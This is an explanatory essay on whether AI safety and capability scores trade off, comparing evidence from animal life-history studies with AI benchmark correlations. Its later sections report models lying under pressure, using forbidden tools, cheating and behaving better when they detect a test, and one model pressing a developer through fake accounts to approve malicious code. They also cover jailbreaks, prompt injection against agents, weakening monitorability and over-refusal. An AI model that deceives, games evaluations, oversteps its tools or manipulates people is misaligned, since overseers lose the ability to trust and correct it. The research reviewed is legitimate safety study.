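Comparisons of individuals often fail to show such tradeoffs. *Intraspecific Variation in Parental Care May Reflect Variation in Parental Quality* (Pilakouta, Hanlon and Smiseth, 2024) summarises two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. Haave-Audet and colleagues reported that studies of animals' observed traits often find little or no evidence of these tradeoffs. Chang and colleagues found that genetic differences associated with better survival were, overall, also associated with higher values of other life-history traits.

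Pilakouta and colleagues added their own study of the burying beetle, which raises its larvae on the carcass of a small animal. They gave every parent the same number of larvae and a carcass of similar size. Parents that stayed with their young longer also lived longer afterwards, which the researchers attribute to differences in the resources the beetles had acquired before breeding. The evidence is modest because the total care parents gave during a half-hour observation had no clear relationship with lifespan, and the researchers did not control how long each parent stayed.

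Differences in resources may explain results like these, but *Positive covariation between current reproduction and subsequent performance in a raptor* notes that a zero or positive correlation may also mean that reproduction does not directly reduce later performance. To separate the two explanations, researchers have to change how hard an animal works and see what happens to it.

Ornithologists change brood sizes experimentally by moving chicks between nests. Winder, Simons and Burke (2025), in *No evidence for a trade-off between reproduction and survival*, combined 58 results from such experiments with 20 from studies of natural differences in the number of eggs. Both groups of studies measured whether the parents survived the year. Birds that naturally laid more eggs survived better, but birds with experimentally enlarged broods survived worse. For the same proportional increase in brood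 size, the odds of survival were about 47% higher in the natural comparisons and 24% lower in the experiments. If a bird's chance of survival would otherwise be 50%, these changes would make it about 60% and 43%, respectively.

Winder and colleagues found a statistically clear difference between the two kinds of study whether they measured brood size in eggs, standard deviations or proportions, but each effect on its own differed clearly from zero only on the proportional scale. The two sets of studies also covered partly different species. Better-quality birds may not fully explain the natural pattern. Winder and colleagues point out that birds may lay fewer eggs in the year before they die, which would also link small clutches to poor survival.

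Despite their paper's title, Winder and colleagues did find a cost of reproduction, but they argue that it is too small to explain why birds of one species don't all lay more eggs. When they projected the effect over a bird's lifetime, the extra chicks roughly or more than made up for the lost years. The cost became serious only when parents had to raise far more young than is normal for their species. The sign of an effect and its practical importance are therefore separate findings, and the comparison of natural clutches gave the wrong sign.

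The relationship changes sign again when we compare species. Species that reproduce quickly tend to have short lives (Tieleman 2018, *Understanding immune function as a pace of life trait requires environmental context*). More reproduction therefore goes with worse survival across species and when an experimenter adds chicks to a nest, but with better survival across individuals of one species. We can't interpret a positive or negative correlation in "birds" without knowing which birds were compared.

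A shared cause can also create a positive correlation across groups when there is no relationship within them. In *Bridging Developmental Boundaries*, researchers raised insects on different diets. Among all 58 insects, those that lived longer as adults tended to lay more eggs (a correlation of about 0.55), but the researchers found no significant relationship within any diet group. The groups were small, so the study could have missed a weak relationship in either direction, but the overall correlation seems to come mainly from the differences in diet.

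### A negative correlation without a tradeoff

The opposite error is to assume from a negative correlation that one thing comes at the expense of the other. Each oak bears both male flowers and female flowers, which turn into acorns. Knops and Koenig (2012), in *Sex Allocation in California Oaks*, collected what fell from 40 trees of three species over five years. Trees that produced more female material produced less male material, as you would expect if each tree divided a fixed supply of resources between them.

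Knops and Koenig attribute the pattern to differences between the sites where the trees grew. Within each species, growth varied threefold and rose with the supply of water and nitrogen. Female production rose with growth in all three species, but male production did so in only one. They suggest this is because oaks make catkins in early spring, when the soil is still wet almost everywhere, while acorns develop over the summer, when some sites are much drier than others. Suppose a tree on a poor site makes 10 kilograms of male material and 40 of female, and one on a good site makes 10 and 90. The male share is 20% for the first tree and 10% for the second, even though the second made its extra acorns without making fewer catkins.

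This explains the drop in the male share better than it explains the drop in the male amount, since a constant amount wouldn't correlate with anything. Differences between species may account for some of the rest. Of the three species, the coast live oak grew the most and put only half as much into male flowers as the other two.

Knops and Koenig reject a tradeoff within these trees, but their data support only the weaker conclusion that the negative correlation is not evidence of one. Good soil could hide a tradeoff in oaks, just as good health can in birds, and the researchers did not experiment on the trees. They also mention that individual trees in this population showed some apparent tradeoffs from year to year, though the patterns varied. The same caution applies to a set of AI models in which safety scores fall as capability rises.

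### Which designs settle the question

Psychologists and biologists draw different lessons about method, partly because they can do different things to their subjects. Psychologists usually advise measuring the same people repeatedly. Moeller (2022) argues in *Averting the Next Credibility Crisis in Psychological Science* that researchers need these repeated measurements to understand how a person changes. For researchers who compare people at one moment, Fisher and colleagues suggest a less demanding safeguard: follow some of those people over time and check whether the patterns found between people match those within each person.

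Even then, Rohrer and Murayama warned, a correlation need not be causal. For instance, bad news may make someone both sad and worried on the same day. *The individualistic fallacy, ecological studies and instrumental variables* makes a similar point about epidemiology, where many researchers believe that associations among individuals are inherently closer to the causal truth than those among groups.

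Biologists rely more on experiments. Tieleman writes that "only experimental studies could unequivocally expose life history trade-offs". In the study she gives as an example, kestrel parents that received extra nestlings were much more likely to die the following winter. The equivalent for language models is to compare two copies of one checkpoint.

However, Tieleman also reviews experiments that made birds work harder, and their results are mixed. Some found that the birds' immune defences suffered, some found no effect, and others found effects only on some measures or only in certain places and years. The result also depends on how large a change the experimenter makes. Adding one chick to a nest of two burdens the parents much more than adding one to a nest of eleven, and in Winder and colleagues' data the species with the smallest clutches suffered most.

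Findings between people and within a person sometimes agree. They did in the four comparisons of mood in Fisher and colleagues' data, and in a study by Brose and colleagues that Naefgen and Gaschler describe. That study tested 101 young adults in 100 sessions each. People with better working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, tended to have better control of attention and less negative mood. Each person's working memory was also better on days when their attention was better and their mood less negative. Naefgen and Gaschler take this as a sign that earlier comparisons between people may have been at least partly informative about what happens within a person. But establishing this agreement for one set of abilities and moods took about 10,000 test sessions.

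## What the comparisons across models have found

Studies that compare finished AI models are observational, because the researchers record differences they did not create. *Safetywashing*, published by Ren and colleagues in July 2024, set the method for such comparisons. Its main result was that safety scores rise with capability on some tests and fall on others. Newer models have since overtaken the ones it tested, but later studies point to the same result.

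### How *Safetywashing* measured the correlations

Ren and colleagues calculate a model's capability score as a weighted sum of its scores on the twelve benchmarks. They use the weights that spread the models as far apart as possible, known as the first principal component. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, since otherwise larger weights would always spread the models further. With only two benchmarks that rose and fell together, both weights would be 0.71. A model 1 standard deviation above average on one benchmark and 0.5 above on the other would score about 1.1.

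The team next gave the same models a safety test and calculated Spearman's correlation between the safety and capability scores. They repeated the procedure with 27 base models, for which the first component captured 78% of the variation in the benchmark results, compared with 71% for the chat models.

They also correlated scores on each safety test with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Where they found no public figure, they estimated it as 6 × the number of weights × the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. By this formula, a model with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. They obtained figures for 21 of the 26 chat models.

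Ren and colleagues use two comparisons to judge which correlations are high. Math scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college admission tests meant to measure much the same thing, correlate at about 0.82. Pairs of capability benchmarks correlate at 0.68 on average across the chat models. A safety test that correlates with capability at 0.8 is therefore about as closely related to it as one capability benchmark is to another. They treat correlations below 0.4 as low.

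### The sign depends on the test

The table shows a selection of their results for chat models. Higher scores always mean safer behaviour.

| Safety test | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | +0.82 | +0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | +0.81 | +0.83 |
| MT-Bench | Giving the kind of answers people prefer in conversation | +0.79 | +0.80 |
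| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | +0.29 | +0.03 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to get round refusals | −0.31 | −0.15 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful choices in text adventure games | −0.50 | −0.32 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 | −0.91 |

The tests at the top and bottom of the table both measure knowledge. A model must know what people consider wrong to do well on ETHICS, while knowing biology lowers its safety score on WMDP. More capable models know more of both, so the sign of the correlation depends on whether the test's designers counted the knowledge as safe or dangerous. Ren and colleagues say that the negative correlation for weapons knowledge is obvious.

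Tests on the same topic can also correlate with capability in opposite directions. In BBQ, a test of social bias, some questions lack the information needed to answer them, and the model should say so. Scores on these questions correlate with capability at −0.37, but the correlation is +0.77 for questions that supply the missing information. The correlations also differ between two tests that researchers describe as measuring robustness to adversaries. The correlation is +0.82 for ANLI, a set of reasoning questions that people chose because earlier models got them wrong, and −0.28 for an attack that adds a computer-generated string of text to a harmful request.

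Ren and colleagues suggest that scores on tests of moral knowledge are more likely to track capability than scores on tests of how a model tends to behave. They warn against relying on this distinction without measuring the correlation. Their results support the warning, since MT-Bench tests behaviour in conversation and its scores still have a correlation of +0.79 with capability.

The smaller correlations are uncertain. If we treat the 26 models as independent, a standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.63 to 0.92 for ETHICS and −0.63 to +0.10 for human-written jailbreaks. The jailbreak result is therefore compatible with no relationship. The true uncertainty is larger, because several of the models come from the same developers and share data and methods.

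### What Ren and colleagues inferred

*Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?* concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks it examined largely track general capability. A developer could raise its scores on these benchmarks by training a bigger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety, which the paper calls "safetywashing". It recommends that anyone who designs a new safety benchmark report its correlation with capability.

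For this purpose, a correlation of −0.5 is as good as one of zero, because in neither case can a developer improve the safety score merely by making the model more capable. Ren and colleagues therefore describe the correlation for MACHIAVELLI as low, although at −0.50 it is further from zero than their threshold of 0.4. The difference matters to a reader looking for signs of a tradeoff, because a negative correlation could be one.

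They reject what they describe as the default assumption, that capability gains are a "rising tide that lifts all boats", safety included, because more capable models also know more that is useful for building weapons. This argument concerns the total risk from a more capable model, and it leaves open how much capability a developer would lose by giving one model more safety training.

The negative correlations also don't show that safety training reduces capability. For example, the correlation for sycophancy was −0.66 among the base models, almost the same as among the chat models. Developers do most of their deliberate safety training after the base model is finished, so a loss of capability in that training cannot explain why the more capable base models were already more sycophantic.

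Ren and colleagues also expect the correlations to change with training methods, which would mean the correlations partly reflect what developers currently do. If developers widely adopted a technique that made larger models harder to attack, robustness would begin to rise with capability, and researchers could move on to other problems.

### Honesty and behaviour under pressure

Some of the same researchers later built a test of honesty meant to keep knowledge out of the score. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) give a model a reason to say something false, such as a request to write misleading publicity. They then ask it about the same fact several times in neutral terms. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief. The model lies if its statement under pressure contradicts that belief, and it is accurate if the belief is true. Its honesty score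 is 1 minus the share of the 1,500 examples in which it lies.

Among ten leading models the team lists, the share of lies ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. The team then correlated accuracy and honesty scores with training compute across 27 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen, Claude and DeepSeek families. The Spearman correlation was +0.87 for accuracy and −0.60 for honesty. The team concluded that scale makes models more accurate but not more honest, and that a high honesty score probably reflects design decisions and fine-tuning.

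The scoring rule may account for part of the negative correlation. When a model has no consistent belief about a fact, the team records this separately, not as a lie, so a model with fewer consistent beliefs has fewer opportunities to lie. Suppose a small model has a consistent belief in half of the examples and a large one in 90%, and each contradicts its belief 40% of the time. The small model lies in 20% of all examples and the large one in 36%, for honesty scores of 0.80 and 0.64. The large model gets a lower score even though both lie equally often when they have a consistent belief.

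*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) instead gives every model the means to do harm and tests whether it uses them. In each of 979 scenarios, a model acting as an agent (a system that carries out tasks with software tools) can use a safe tool or a forbidden one, and is told that both would complete the task. The safe tool always returns an error. The researchers then send up to twelve increasingly urgent messages, for example about a deadline or a loss of money, and record whether the model ever uses the forbidden tool.

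Sehwag and colleagues tested twelve models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and the Qwen family. OpenAI's o3 used a forbidden tool in 10.5% of scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 79.0%. They measured capability by each model's rating on LMArena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The Pearson correlation with capability was about 0.10. They describe this as a correlation with safety in the text but with harmful choices in the chart caption, so the sign is unclear.

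Sehwag and colleagues conclude that "smarter" models are not inherently safer, which is sound because Gemini 2.5 Pro had one of the highest ratings and the worst safety result. They also conclude that capability is "largely decoupled" from this kind of safety, but twelve models are too few to support that. The 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.10 runs from about −0.50 to +0.64, so a fairly strong relationship in either direction remains possible.

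One team uses LMArena ratings to represent capability, but Ren and colleagues included the same leaderboard, under its earlier name, among their *safety* tests, as a measure of how well a model fits human preferences. It correlated with their capability score at 0.62.

The correlation could also depend on how much pressure the test puts on the models. Without any pressure, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 were almost equally safe, using the forbidden tool in 3.7% and 3.6% of scenarios. Under pressure, they used it in 77.8% and 12.2%.

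### Larger sets of tests

In the broadest recent comparison, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (September 2026), Desai, Truong and colleagues ran 53 models from 31 families on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capability and 39 for safety. The open models ranged from half a billion to 685 billion weights. The team dropped eight benchmarks because the models' scores were too close together or depended too much on how the models formatted their answers. They then calculated Spearman's correlation between every pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks and averaged the results by topic, such as reasoning, bias or privacy.

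Capability benchmarks mostly ranked models similarly, even when they covered different topics, while safety benchmarks often ranked them differently even on the same topic. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, many correlations between pairs of tests were close to zero or negative. Desai and colleagues do not take this as proof that the tests are bad, since a topic such as bias may cover several distinct things. But a single safety score has much weaker support in the data than a single capability score. If an analyst averages several safety tests and correlates the average with capability, the result will depend heavily on which tests were included.

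Scores on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability than with one another. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlation with capability was strongly negative. The accuracy score on BBQ, often the only bias result that developers publish for a new commercial model, correlated more strongly with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias. Desai and colleagues explain this with a question that says only that Maria and John often go to the gym, then asks which of them is strong. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly.

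How a test is scored also matters. Benchmarks in which another language model judged the answers correlated more strongly with one another than benchmarks on the same topic did.

One result does look like a tradeoff. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, and the relationship was strong. Refusing harmless requests, known as over-refusal, makes a model less useful but not necessarily less capable. A model that declines to explain how to kill a computer process may know how to do it. Because the result comes from comparing different models, it does not show whether a given developer could reduce one kind of refusal without reducing the other.

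Desai and colleagues repeated their analysis separately for the 27 models released before October 2024 and the 26 released after, and their findings held in both groups. This supports the older work, because it suggests that the mix of positive and negative correlations was not limited to the models of early 2024.

### Small models and small rosters

A narrower study, *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Shaik, Li and Luo, 2026), evaluated 26 small models, with 124 million to 4 billion weights, on five sets of safety tests. Safety scores did not consistently rise or fall with model size, and a model that did well on one set could rank far lower on another.

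With models this weak, the scoring can be misleading. On several tests, a harmful answer scores 0, a refusal scores 1, and anything else scores 0.5. A model that answers every request with gibberish would average 0.5. A fluent model that refuses 40% of harmful requests and complies with the rest would average 0.4 and rank lower.

*ELBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI in education, is at the other end of the range. Across nine models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, safety correlated at −0.35 with general capability and at −0.83 with performance on basic school tasks. The first figure has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.82 to +0.41, so it is little evidence of a trade-off. The second is harder to attribute to chance, but two of the nine are specialised education models, which may differ from the rest in many ways. The general capability score is also narrower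 than its name suggests, because models differ on it mainly in competition mathematics.

Results from so few models can change when more are added. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety tests for agents, found a correlation of −0.64 between two safety scores across seven models and initially interpreted it as a trade-off, but dropped that interpretation when the correlation across 18 models was +0.02. Testing the same models in more languages doesn't substitute for testing more models. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) has 100 data points from ten models in ten languages, and its correlation of 0.47 between general knowledge and resistance to attacks almost disappears once each model's and each language's average is removed.

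### Training compute as a stand-in for capability

Some of these studies, including the honesty study, use training compute in place of a capability score. In 2024 this made little difference for base models, whose capability scores in *Safetywashing* correlated at 0.965 with compute. For chat models, the two measures already gave different results on some safety tests. For example, resistance to human-written jailbreaks correlated at −0.31 with capability but only −0.15 with compute.

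Compute has since become a poorer guide. One reason is that developers now get large gains in capability from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. The formula of 6 × weights × tokens, applied to the pretraining data, leaves this stage out. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, makes the same point about pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a base model predicts text. More compute normally lowers the loss, but the loss does not reflect what the model learns afterwards. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on Kaplan's article, lists these figures for four OpenAI models:

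| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the best loss of the four but ranks third on capability. GPT-4o and o1 have about the same loss but differ by 15.5 points on capability. The gap is smaller among Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which have nearly equal losses and capability scores of 130, 133 and 140.

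Leaving out reinforcement learning matters even more for safety because, as Kaplan notes, this is also the stage where models learn to be helpful, honest and harmless. An estimate based on pretraining therefore omits a stage that can change both capability and safety scores.

Better algorithms weaken the link further, because they let a developer build a more capable model with the same compute. Outsiders also know less about how much compute the leading models used. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, cites Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as writing that people tend to overestimate the compute behind the company's models. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier of capability.

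We can calculate how much this matters. Suppose that safety correlates with compute at a, and capability correlates with compute at b, across the same models. The correlation between safety and capability must then lie within

ab ± √((1−a²)(1−b²)).

This also holds for Spearman's correlation, which is an ordinary correlation between ranks. In the honesty study by Ren and colleagues, the correlation with compute is −0.60 for honesty (a) and 0.87 for accuracy (b). The correlation between honesty and accuracy across those 27 models must therefore be negative, somewhere between about −0.91 and −0.13. If b fell to 0.6 in a newer group of models and a stayed the same, the range would be −1.00 to +0.28, and the correlations with compute would no longer determine the sign.

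### What the correlations can forecast

A correlation across released models accurately describes those models on those tests, and it can support a forecast about similar ones. If we assume the scores are roughly bell-shaped, we can convert Spearman's correlation into the chance that the more capable of two randomly chosen models also scores as safer. For the chat models in *Safetywashing*, this chance is about 81% on ETHICS, 39% on human-written jailbreaks and 15% on biosecurity knowledge. A forecaster who knew only that a new model was more capable could be fairly confident that it would score higher on ETHICS and have more knowledge of dangerous biology, but would learn little about its resistance to jailbreaks.

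Such forecasts can fail when models or training methods change. On TruthfulQA, larger models at first did worse than smaller ones because they repeated popular misconceptions more often. Even larger models later reversed this trend, and by 2024 the correlation between TruthfulQA scores and capability was +0.81.

Ren and colleagues propose using the correlations to decide which safety problems to work on. If a problem shrinks as models become more capable, they argue, safety researchers should spend their time on problems that will persist or get worse, such as weapons knowledge. Following this advice requires only a forecast, so a research funder doesn't need to know whether fixing those problems would reduce capability.

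## Other reasons why safety and capability scores move together

To learn how much safety reduces capability, we have to ask why safety and capability scores are correlated. A shared budget is one possible reason. Some other factors make the two scores rise together, others make safety seem to fall as capability rises, and small samples can do either.

### Newer models get more work of both kinds

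A reader of *Safetywashing* objected in an online forum that its correlations might reflect the history of AI more than the benchmarks themselves. More capable models tend to be newer, and developers of newer models can draw on more safety research. Safety and capability scores would then rise together even if neither affected the other. The reader added that the strongly negative correlation for weapons knowledge might turn positive if developers started to remove dangerous knowledge from their newest models, a technique called unlearning. Anyone who wanted a benchmark to have a low correlation could also get one by picking more models with extra safety training.

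One of the paper's authors replied and agreed that the correlations do not establish a causal link between capability and a safety benchmark. The correlations depend on which capability benchmarks and models are used, and the team did not claim they would hold for more capable models or new safety techniques. The author still defended using the correlations to choose research problems.

The author also thought the method made most sense within one class of models, built with the same mix of techniques, or even within one family. Base models and chat models are separate classes. Their correlations differed on tests of truthfulness and toxicity, but less, and less consistently, than the team had expected.

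Some evidence supports both halves of the reader's explanation. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, has studied more than 30 leading systems, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes their capabilities as developing extraordinarily fast. Safeguards improved too. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says the institute's testers needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak, a general way round a model's safety rules, in one generation of models and several hours in a later one, roughly a 40-fold increase. But the testers could still get round every system's safeguards, and protection varied between companies.

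If release date were the only link between the two scores, their correlation would be the product of each score's correlation with date. For example, if capability correlated with date at 0.8 and safety at 0.6, they would correlate with each other at 0.48, even though changing one would not affect the other.

A model's developer can also affect both its safety and its capability scores. *Safety, or Just Capability?* tested about 40 models from 12 developers on whether they would resort to blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios and whether they would comply with harmful requests written as jailbreaks. Among the more capable models, the share of decisions in which a model avoided blackmail and leaks ranged from 1% to 100%. After an adjustment for capability, differences between developers accounted for about a third of the variation in rank on the blackmail and leaks test and more than half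 on the jailbreak test. Chance would produce part of this, because each developer contributed only a few models. The correlation between safety and capability rises if the developers of the most capable models are also the most careful about safety, and falls if they neglect it.

Extra safety work cannot explain all of the positive correlations, because some appear in base models, before most of that work begins. Ren and colleagues found a correlation between capability and TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, of 0.70 among base models and 0.81 among chat models. The explanation is more plausible for jailbreak resistance, which depends heavily on post-training, but *Safetywashing* found negative correlations on those tests. If newer models did get more safety work, something else outweighed its effect.

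### Safety tests that measure capability

Among base models, TruthfulQA scores rise with capability, probably because a model that knows more repeats fewer misconceptions. In other tests, the link to capability comes from the way researchers calculate the score.

Calibration is a good example. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that it gets 70% of its answers right when it is 70% confident. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, which also rewards accuracy. In its simplest form, the score is the average of (c − y)², where c is the model's confidence in an answer, from 0 to 1, and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better.

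Now take all the answers that a model gives with confidence c, and suppose that a share a of them are right. Each right answer adds (1 − c)² and each wrong one adds c², so their average is

a(1 − c)² + (1 − a)c² = (a − c)² + a(1 − a).

The first term on the right is the calibration error, the squared gap between accuracy and confidence. The second term, refinement, does not include that gap, and above 50% accuracy it shrinks as the model gets more answers right.

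Suppose a weak model gets 60% of its answers right and is always 60% confident. It is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. A strong model gets 90% right but is always 100% confident. Its score is 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. The strong model has the better (lower) Brier score even though it is overconfident.

This happens with real models too. Ren and colleagues found that, across chat models, accuracy on MMLU had a correlation of about 0.96 with calibration measured by the Brier score, but only 0.20 with calibration error alone. For image classifiers, the correlations were 0.99 and 0.15. If a company published its Brier scores as evidence of safety, those scores would mostly reflect its models' accuracy.

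The Brier score can still be useful for comparing methods on a single model. Suppose the weak model had originally been 90% confident in every answer. Its Brier score would have been 0.09 + 0.24 = 0.33. A method that lowered its confidence to 60% without changing any answers would improve the score to 0.24, and all of that improvement would be in calibration. Ren and colleagues accept this use but call comparisons across models highly misleading. They recommend the calibration error both for comparing methods on one model and for comparing models. The calibration error was 11.5% higher on average in chat models than in base models, a change that the correlations do not show.

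Some robustness tests have a similar problem. AdvGLUE adds typos, paraphrases and other changes meant to mislead a model to ordinary language tasks. Its scores correlate with capability at 0.66, but scores on the ordinary tasks correlate at 0.62. The misleading changes, which make AdvGLUE a safety test, barely affect the correlation.

Researchers have used one benchmark, GPQA, to measure both safety and capability. GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions, and its designers hoped it would help researchers study how people can supervise systems that know more than they do. Ren and colleagues therefore tested it as a safety benchmark and found a correlation of 0.78 with capability. *Safety, or Just Capability?* used GPQA as half of its capability score.

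The same set of model answers can show a strong or weak correlation with capability, depending on the formula used to score them. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what AI agents did and labels each record safe or unsafe. The official score, F1, combines how many of the unsafe records the model catches with how often its "unsafe" labels are correct. Across 20 models, F1 had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, while the share of safe records labelled correctly had a correlation of only 0.16. F1 is also a poor measure of judgement, because a program can score well by labelling every record unsafe. About 53% of the records are unsafe, so that program would get an F1 of 2 × 0.527/(1 + 0.527), or 0.69. Five of the 21 models with usable results scored lower.

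### Tests that count failure as safe

Scoring rules can also push the correlation down. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) tests AI agents on 110 malicious tasks, such as finding a passport forger and ordering a fake passport, using imitation tools. Each task has a checklist, which might include whether the agent used the right tools in the right order and wrote to the right address. The harm score is the average share of the checklist that the agent completes.

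The harm score includes skill for a good reason. Some jailbreaks make a model too incoherent to be much use to a criminal, yet earlier tests still counted them as great successes. But *Safety, or Just Capability?* measures safety as one minus the harm score, so an agent that tries to order the passport and fails counts as safe. Two of Google's models show this effect.

| | Gemini 1.0 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
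|---|---|---|
| Harmful tasks refused | 75.5% | 78.4% |
| Score on harmful tasks it did not refuse | 29.3% | 69.5% |
| Score on similar harmless tasks | 39.7% | 64.6% |
| Harm score | 7.4% | 15.7% |

The newer model refused slightly more often, but its harm score was twice as high because it was much better at the tasks it attempted. Multiplying the share of tasks each model attempted by its score on them gives 7.2% for Gemini 1.0 Pro and 15.0% for its successor, close to the reported harm scores. If Gemini 1.0 Pro had scored as well as its successor on the tasks it attempted, the same calculation would give it about 17%, and it would have ranked as less safe.

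Web agents can also look safe because they lack the ability to complete a harmful action. *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026) studied attacks that trick an agent into a harmful action while it uses a website. Attacks that aimed to make agents misuse their permissions succeeded 80.9% of the time on average. When the researchers checked by hand the attacks that failed without a refusal, they traced most of the failures to the agents' limited abilities. Some agents repeated useless actions until time ran out, and others chose the wrong part of the page.

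The way a benchmark scores unusable output can also affect the correlation between safety and capability. InjecAgent tests whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the text that it reads. In the audit, Llama-3.1 8B gave valid output on only 116 of 300 items, and it resisted 32% of the attacks in those items. If every invalid output counts as a successful attack, the figure falls to 12%, and if every one counts as safe, it rises to 74%. A score of 74% would put it ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored 71% and gave valid output on 297 items. More capable models tended to give valid output more often, with a correlation of 0.55. Counting invalid output as safe therefore mainly helps weak models and lowers the correlation between safety and capability, while counting it as a successful attack raises that correlation.

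Lack of skill doesn't explain all the low harm scores. Mistral Large 2 had a harm score of 82.2% and Llama-3.1 8B had 3.1%, mostly because Mistral refused 1.1% of the tasks and Llama refused 93.9%. The audit also compared AgentHarm with a separate test of resistance to jailbreaks. After adjusting for knowledge, it found a correlation of 0.72 between the two safety scores across 19 models, with a wide 95% interval of 0.17 to 0.97. AgentHarm therefore seems to measure willingness as well as skill, and either could produce a negative correlation between its safety score and capability.

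### Models that recognise a test

A safety score is also misleading if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Newer models seem to recognise tests more often. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic found Claude Sonnet 4.5 far better at recognising tests than earlier models, and that the later Mythos Preview was more aware of being tested than Opus 4.6.

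The LessWrong user cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, compares more recent figures from Anthropic. Anthropic analysed its models' internal activity during automated safety audits and scored whether a model treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice. This happened in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema points out that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changes the model's behaviour, so we can't tell from the percentages whether the audit results are too favourable, or by how much.

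A small experiment gives a first estimate for one kind of behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, another LessWrong user, peralice (2026), gave models a task with a tempting shortcut that amounted to cheating. Some runs began with an extra line telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
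|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The line made little difference to the older model but cut the newer one's cheating by about four-fifths, which doubled the gap between them from 23 percentage points to 46. A benchmark that the newer model could recognise would therefore exaggerate its safety advantage. If the newer model is also more capable, this raises the correlation between safety and capability.

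The experiment took a couple of days and the comparison used a single environment, and peralice calls the results very tentative. But other observations in the same post support the idea. On a wider set of such traps, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5, the next best model, about 30%. Yet Fable 5.2 cheated on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws, and it seemed to lie and take advantage of weak grading about as much as Opus 5.5. It may have become better at recognising traps without becoming much more honest.

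Even specialists with extensive access to a model can struggle to separate these possibilities. During a UK AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested. They disagree about whether newer models behaved better because their training had improved or because they were aware of being tested.

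The same incident suggests that test awareness can also make behaviour worse. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, repeated the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation, and attacked. A model that is quicker to suspect a simulation could then get a lower safety score, which would reduce the correlation. But the belief can't fully explain the attacks, because Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers advise treating harmful behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

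Capable models might also score well on safety because testers miss more of their misbehavior. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving system are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they anticipated. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats its counts of attempted cheating as minimums because its monitor may miss some attempts. In peralice's tests, Fable 5.2's descriptions of its solutions did not match its code, but they were so convincing that the graders' correct accusations of cheating at first looked like errors.

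If two models each cheat in 20% of tasks, and a monitor catches 90% of the weaker model's cheating but only half of the stronger one's, the weaker model would score 82 for safety and the stronger one 90, where the score is the percentage of tasks with no detected cheating. Nobody has published the detection rates that would show how large this effect is across real models.

### Small and related rosters

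*Safety, or Just Capability?* initially showed an apparent tradeoff between two safety scores: how often a model correctly labelled harmless records as safe in R-Judge, and one minus its harm score in AgentHarm. The correlation was −0.64 across seven models, but the tradeoff disappeared when the roster grew to 18 models and the correlation rose to +0.02.

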